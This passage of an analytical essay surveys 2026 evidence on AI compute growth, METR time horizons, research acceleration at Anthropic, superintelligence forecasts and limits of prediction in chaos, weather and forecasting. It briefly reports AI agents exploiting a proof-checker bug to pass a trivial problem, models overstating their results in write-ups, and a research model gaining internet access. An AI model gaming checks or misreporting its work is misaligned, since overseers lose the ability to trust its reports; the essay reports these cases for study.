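Recent figures for chips are lower. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip sales reflect both cheaper computing and higher spending, so this 2.5-fold growth replaces the product of the first two factors (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75). Effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year.

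Spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for another decade. By Fortune's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, a 1.8-fold rise from about $410 billion in 2025. If their spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, within six years. The Next Web reports that the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they are spending more than their businesses bring in.

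| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three past trends continue | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 10 billion-fold |
| Chip sales grow 2.5-fold, algorithms improve threefold | 7.5-fold | 24,000-fold | 560 million-fold |
| Spending stays flat, hardware and algorithms keep improving | 4.5-fold | 1,800-fold | 3.4 million-fold |

Revenue could support more spending for a while. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that revenue at the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Power is another constraint. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026 by Epoch AI's ranking, used an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers alone.

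Even the slowest rate in the table would have large effects. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years. Almost any organisation could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can afford now, even if AI never became more capable than today's best. They call this "cognitive industrialization". But more effective compute does not guarantee superintelligence. They think capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase, or at some rate in between.

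### Four routes and their obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could also work in combination.

**Scaling** means building larger models, training them on more data and running more copies. One obstacle is that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, a problem called the "data wall". Models can write their own training text, but repeated training on unfiltered output can make them worse. A more promising method is to use extra computation to improve a model's answers, then train the next model on the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the data wall to slow progress rather than stop it. The cost of chips and energy could be a bigger obstacle. Adding chips also helps less if they spend most of their time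 waiting for data from memory or from one another.

**A change of method** may be necessary because they report fairly broad agreement that the current method is not enough even for AGI. Current models do not keep learning from experience after training as people do, and they still make poor decisions in changing situations. Researchers may fix this by adding to the current method, or they may need a new design, and nobody can forecast when one will appear.

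A deeper obstacle on this route is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle whether AI can form fundamentally new concepts, because people had already defined the concepts used to state the problems.

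**Groups of AGIs** might get past that barrier even if each member stayed near human level. They could share information much faster than people do, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Hardware alone has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Adding more AGIs may also help less than expected, because human groups gain from members who know different things, while a million copies of one model may all miss the same idea.

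**Recursive improvement** has to overcome the rising difficulty of research. Progress in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Training more people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run that many on the same budget after little more than a year, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

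Recursive improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. In one simulated mathematics conference they describe, an AI agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some protested and organised a boycott. Selecting for high scores can produce cheating instead of ability, and the problem gets worse once people can no longer judge the answers themselves.

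The last obstacle on their list, a deliberate slowdown, could affect all four routes.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

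The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, it underestimated how long those tasks are, which could also bias the doubling time.

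However, the same proportional increase in the horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling of the time people need added roughly the same amount of difficulty. The recent growth in horizons, from one hour upwards, therefore happened outside the range where progress was easiest.

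### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

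In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that guess because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The unredacted figures cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks.

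Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in research work. Effective compute used to grow 11.25-fold a year, so it would have to grow 11.25<sup>2</sup>, or about 127-fold. If chips still contribute a factor of 3.75, algorithms have to contribute 34 instead of 3, which means 3.2 times as many doublings a year. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

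If computing for experiments matters as much as thinking, the amount of thinking must rise by the square of the speed-up, to between 4 and 9 times its old level. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, roughly twelvefold, but this is weak evidence because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

A different calculation gives a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if each line is as good as before and the code is at least as concise, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree.

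Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the acceleration makes full automation of AI research look closer but is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent almost any gain from extra thinking. But a shortage could still start to matter later, and researchers may be able to discover some algorithms only by training larger models.

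### Better prediction and better experiments

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) provides evidence that does not come from test questions. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is always 1/2, and 0.29 if p is always 3/4. OpenAI published its models' loss on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

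Under standard scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, we would expect a slowdown instead, because each further tenfold increase in computing normally lowers the loss by less than the one before. So something besides the amount of computing has improved. But the record covers only one company and one kind of text, and a model can become much better at predicting code without improving as much at deciding what to write.

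TasteVal, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), comes closer to measuring that second ability. A model chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this result carries over to real laboratories, it would ease the compute bottleneck.

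### Where AI researchers still fail

AI models have done poorly on other tests of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

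In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR has seen a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

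These failures don't necessarily contradict TasteVal's results. Choosing the next experiment is easier when someone has already set the task and decided what counts as success. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to invent the method, and in Kirgis and colleagues' test it also had to decide what would make a convincing answer. The tests also used different models, and at the rate of improvement on TasteVal, a six-month gap between models would mean a fourfold difference in efficiency.

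Epoch AI found a similar divide when it checked several measures of AI capability for acceleration. Progress had sped up on three, which mainly involve programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

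### Naam, Patel and Narayanan

Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. One forecast, extrapolated from METR's chart and Epoch index scores, put the time horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

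These horizons require success on 80% of tasks, a much stricter standard than 50%. The forecast of 26.7 hours is close to the horizon METR later measured for public models at 50%, so part of the gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's tests. When Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

Some tasks at work may also be impossible for anyone, because the instructions are wrong or the idea does not work. If 10% are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the rest. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data he used.

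A 133-fold gap is a little over seven doublings, or about two years at METR's rate, so the gap alone would delay the forecasts without refuting them. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen, and success on benchmarks will be a poor guide to when AI can run a research programme. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, though.

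On the other side of this dispute, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), although he agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Against the objection that AI can't do creative research, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics. AI went from a gold-medal score in a school competition in July 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later. A failure on open-ended research in October 2026 might be out of date just as quickly.

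Arvind Narayanan replies that creativity cannot be checked automatically. Mathematics partly supports both men. A computer can check a finished proof, but it cannot check whether a new concept is worth defining, and the Riemann hypothesis has remained unproved since 1859. In AI research, a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, so a large part of the work resembles proving a known conjecture. But each check may require an expensive training run, and a low loss doesn't show that researchers chose the right goal.

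Patel's argument is therefore stronger for improvements to known methods, and Narayanan's is stronger for finding the missing ingredients that Genewein and colleagues describe. Which argument matters more depends on whether improving present methods is enough.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, denies that the laboratories know how to build superintelligence. The agreement that current methods are incomplete supports him. But Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and only a few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Laboratories made that progress without a complete plan. Newport's objection is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it does not show that superintelligence is far away.

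### Deliberate delays

Developers have also begun to slow themselves down. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so it could improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

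So far these delays are small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its staff can still use the previous models. A long, coordinated pause would matter much more. Genewein and colleagues think a serious accident could make further scaling politically impossible, but they expect commercial and military rivalry to create pressure to continue.

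Pressure for a pause may grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts that seem to compete often concern different events. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concerns only research inside Anthropic.

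| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | AI does nearly all of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
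| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Cotra presents her date as a naive extrapolation, so it is conditional and should not count as her best guess. Both of Todd's forecasts could come true without superintelligence following, if progress then ran into one of the obstacles above. Erdil can consistently give a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years and a median of 2040 for full automation.

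Recent forecasts give little reason to trust one side over the other. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario "AI 2027". Yet Naam calculates that the same scenario overstates the horizons inside OpenAI and Google more than a hundredfold. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main risks in the AI safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. He thinks the competitive culture of the leading laboratories amplifies alarm.

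None of these forecasts explicitly addresses the standard of Genewein and colleagues, but extending METR's trend gives a very rough date for meeting it. Ten thousand experts who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours, which is about 7.4 million times the present horizon of 27 hours, or 23 doublings. AI would get there in the second half of 2033 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 2040 if it doubles every seven months. This calculation treats a whole research field's work as one long software task with a checkable answer, and it accepts success half the time although the standard requires reliability. Both assumptions make the dates too early, unless AI research itself speeds up the trend.

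## How much can be known or predicted from the evidence there is

Any superintelligence would start with the evidence people already have, from telescope images to medical records and election polls. The third premise of the optimistic argument is that very high intelligence yields solutions to most problems people care about. This premise therefore depends on how much can be learned from that evidence. The evidence can fall short in three ways.

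A reasoner may have too little data to identify a real pattern. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads four times in a row cannot tell whether it is biased. More tosses would help. In more complex cases, greater sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few observations, would also help.

Some forecasting error is irreducible, meaning that it remains even for a reasoner who knows the pattern exactly. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins, counts the heads, and makes a new coin whose chance of landing heads equals that share. If 55 of the tosses land heads, the best forecast for the new coin is a 55% chance of heads. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A perfect reasoner who has seen all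 100 tosses averages 0.2475, which is only 1% better. A reasoner who also had high-speed video of the new coin in mid-air might do much better, because irreducible error depends on the evidence available.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Precise enough measurements would let us predict what happens next, but the precision needed multiplies with each further step into the future.

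### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, that people use very little of the evidence they have. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and stars start to change brightness one at a time, once a second, in what looks like a binary code. The signal stops after about six weeks, when scientists have 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture of a world with five spatial dimensions. A second picture arrives ten years later and shows that things in that world move. The third shows how they accelerate, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

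Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He accepts that the evidence limits what it could infer. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out no more than half of the remaining probability, so it takes at least 20 bits to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. A picture usually contains far fewer useful bits than its size suggests, because neighbouring points look alike. But he argues that the limit is still far above what human scientists achieve.

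A computational physicist who writes as titotal tested the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). If the apple turns slightly between two frames, an observer might be able to infer solid objects in three dimensions. Three frames could suggest acceleration. Each later frame adds less, and an observer would learn almost nothing new from the 2,001st.

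Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side in such a video show no visible sign of this. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal puts the pull at about 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such a force in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect. Early evidence for it included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

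Simpler explanations also fit the video. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. To favour Newton's law, an observer would have to assume an unseen object some 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in view. titotal adds that the apple and the grass in his illustrations were made by graphics programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

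The two writers disagree partly because they are discussing different achievements. A mind that lists every simple mathematical theory will eventually list general relativity, perhaps before it sees an apple. titotal is asking whether the mind would have reason to believe the theory, and three frames of video give it almost none. A better reasoner can learn more from an experiment, but someone still has to do the experiment. Yudkowsky's story supports titotal on this, because the humans outwit the aliens only after gaining access to the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn far more than the aliens had.

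How much more is an open question, and on some tasks current AI still learns less efficiently than people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and they expect real-world learning to stay slow because mistakes on the road are costly. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Any limit on the speed of learning must therefore be very loose, and the group sees no reason why machines could not come closer to it than people do. (The teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move.)

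In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen accepts that more computing greatly improves performance in mathematics, coding and chess. He expects diminishing returns when it is applied to societies, markets and ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but not which person will commit which crime at what moment, since nobody has reliable minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances.

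Heylighen makes a good case that returns diminish eventually, but he does not show that they have already diminished at the human level. He himself expects that, where the data are good, neural networks will find patterns that people have missed, such as molecular causes of cancer.

### The horizon formula

Chaos allows a more exact calculation. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e<sub>0</sub> and doubles every D days. After t days it has grown to e<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>t/D</sup>. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, the prediction horizon T, meaning the number of days until that happens, is:

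T = D · log<sub>2</sub>(E/e<sub>0</sub>)

Better measurements reduce the initial error, e<sub>0</sub>, but they extend the prediction horizon only in proportion to the logarithm of the improvement. If errors double every two days, measurements that are ten times more accurate extend the horizon by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 6.6 days.

| Improvement in measurement | Days added to the horizon |
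|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 |
| 10-fold | 6.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 20 |
| million-fold | 40 |
| billion-fold | 60 |

The measurement effort required can grow even faster than the table suggests. When instruments make independent random errors, averaging 100 readings reduces the error tenfold, so a 1,000-fold improvement takes a million times as many readings. A superintelligence could lower e<sub>0</sub> by designing better instruments and combining their readings more skilfully, but further analysis of the same readings would soon stop helping.

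*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps of at least L = 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces where the two paths meet it differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is five times the original distance.

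Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows. For a real 80-gram pinball, the quantum limit is about ten million times finer, but by his formula that would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

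Errors in Heninger's simulated ball grow at a single rate, but errors in the atmosphere grow at many rates because small swirls of air change faster than large ones. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that this can limit how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, however precise the measurements, unless they are perfect. Errors in the smallest swirls double quickly and spread to slightly larger ones, and so on. In his main case, the time an error takes to spread to swirls twice as large falls by 37% each time the starting size is halved.

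Suppose an error in features 1,000 kilometres wide takes three days to spoil the forecast for features 2,000 kilometres wide. Observing features half as wide then extends the forecast by 63% of three days, or about 1.9 days, and each further halving adds 63% of the previous gain.

| Smallest features measured accurately | Horizon for features 2,000 km wide |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 days |
| 500 km | 4.9 days |
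| 250 km | 6.1 days |
| 125 km | 6.8 days |
| 1 km | 8.1 days |

Further halvings add almost nothing, because the series 1 + 0.63 + 0.63<sup>2</sup> + … sums to 2.7, which limits the total to 2.7 times three days, or 8.1 days. With his own simplified equations, Lorenz estimated limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The result depends on how energy is divided among swirls of different sizes. If the small ones carry little enough of it, the hard limit disappears and the logarithmic formula applies again.

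Simulations with modern weather models give similar results. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, to about two weeks. It found much less room to improve thunderstorm forecasts.

### AI and the weather

AI has improved weather forecasts a great deal within these limits. Conventional models calculate the movement of air from physical equations, while the newer AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) shows that Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

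Hurricane forecasts are a more demanding test because lives depend on them. The news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a newer DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 season, by up to 30% at five days. It matched the official forecasts on storm strength.

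An extra day of warning is worth a lot to people who have to evacuate. It is also about the gain we would expect from the horizon formula, since if errors double every two days, making them 29% smaller gives one more day. Better forecasts than those of the hurricane centre's experts were therefore possible, but even an improvement this large does not let anyone predict the date of a landfall a month ahead.

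Some researchers think the two-week limit is wrong. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched what later happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But finding those starting conditions required knowing the later weather, so the method can't be used to forecast. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, its errors fell by at most 21%, so much of the original gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

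AI models may also be poor tools for measuring how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig made very small changes to the starting conditions of the AI model Pangu-Weather. Such changes grow very quickly at first in physical simulations but did not in Pangu-Weather, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that weather is predictable without limit.

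As AI Impacts notes, people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they cannot predict its exact course. Averages, for example, can depend on things that change slowly, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* (Ham, Kim and Luo, 2019) describes a neural network that made useful forecasts of El Niño up to a year and a half ahead. Such forecasts help a farmer decide what to plant, though they can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day. Statistical prediction fails when the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, as they may in politics or markets.

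### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reported discouraging results from the largest public test of predicting individual lives. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 families from the Fragile Families study, which had followed American children from birth. The data included up to 12,942 facts about each family, collected between birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They could see the true outcomes for half of the families and were judged on their predictions for others.

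The organisers measured accuracy with R<sup>2</sup>, the share by which a method reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than when predicting the average. A simple model using four facts that social scientists had chosen about each family did almost as well as the most complex machine learning.

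Two of the limits are mixed together here, so the result doesn't establish that lives are mostly unpredictable. The teams had three times as many facts per family as they had families, so even a strong pattern could have been hard to find. The researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, trace some errors to having too few examples to learn from, and others to things the survey had never asked about and to events that happened after it.

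A superintelligence could reduce the first kind of error because it would know about many other families. It could also suggest better questions for the next survey. But no analysis of the answers could reveal a death or a chance meeting in the years after the survey.

### Elections and wars

The sceptics' clearest prediction is about geopolitical forecasting. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

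The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting is a good example for the sceptics and that the room for improvement may be small, but notes that better forecasters have kept appearing. In 1980, professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with no special access who consistently did better. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts that beat individual forecasters.

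*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an older paper by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, explains why people kept their lead over machines in forecasting for so long. World politics is hard for algorithms to predict, it argues, because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Language models can read the news directly, which removes part of the difficulty with data.

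In *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that uses only questions about future events, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. The gap was smaller by October 2025, when the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the EA Forum. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

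Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes that comparison in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench are two years old and cover different questions from those the AI models now answer. If the recent questions are easier, the models will look better than they are.

Direct contests largely avoid this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human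 forecasters.

The most careful comparison comes from a series of Metaculus contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
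| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time. People did somewhat better in the individual rankings, where professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team made up of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so only the best systems have caught up.

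A tie is not a meaningful win, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists their predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. For forecasting, it is more defensible to say that events will soon refute the prediction than that they already have. The AI team closed nearly the whole gap within about a year, but its gain from spring to summer was too small to be significant. So far, the results are consistent with both a plateau at the human level and a trend that is about to pass it.

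### How much better forecasts could get

In August 2026, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how far the limit of forecasting lies above human ability. His Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* begins with the case for a plateau. Daniel Reeves, who argues for one, co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' earnings. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone can know about these outcomes.

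Alexander answers that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to keep matches uncertain, with salary caps and rules that help weak teams recruit. Many questions in world politics are easier to predict, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. On the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat their own baseline by 0.13, about three times as much.

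He then makes three guesses about the limit, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. To illustrate each guess, he imagines a betting market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and works out the probability the best possible AI would give it on average.

| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Probability it would give |
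|---|---|---|
| It gains as much over people as markets gained over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| It gains as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, gained over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| People are as far from the limit as they are in chess | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that these figures rest on rough arithmetic, and people may not be as far from perfection in politics as in chess. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. His table also suggests how both sides could be partly right. An AI could consistently beat every human team, as the AI Futures Project expects, while most of the uncertainty remained irreducible, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Under the most generous assumption, even the best possible forecaster would give only a 62% chance to something that was about to happen.

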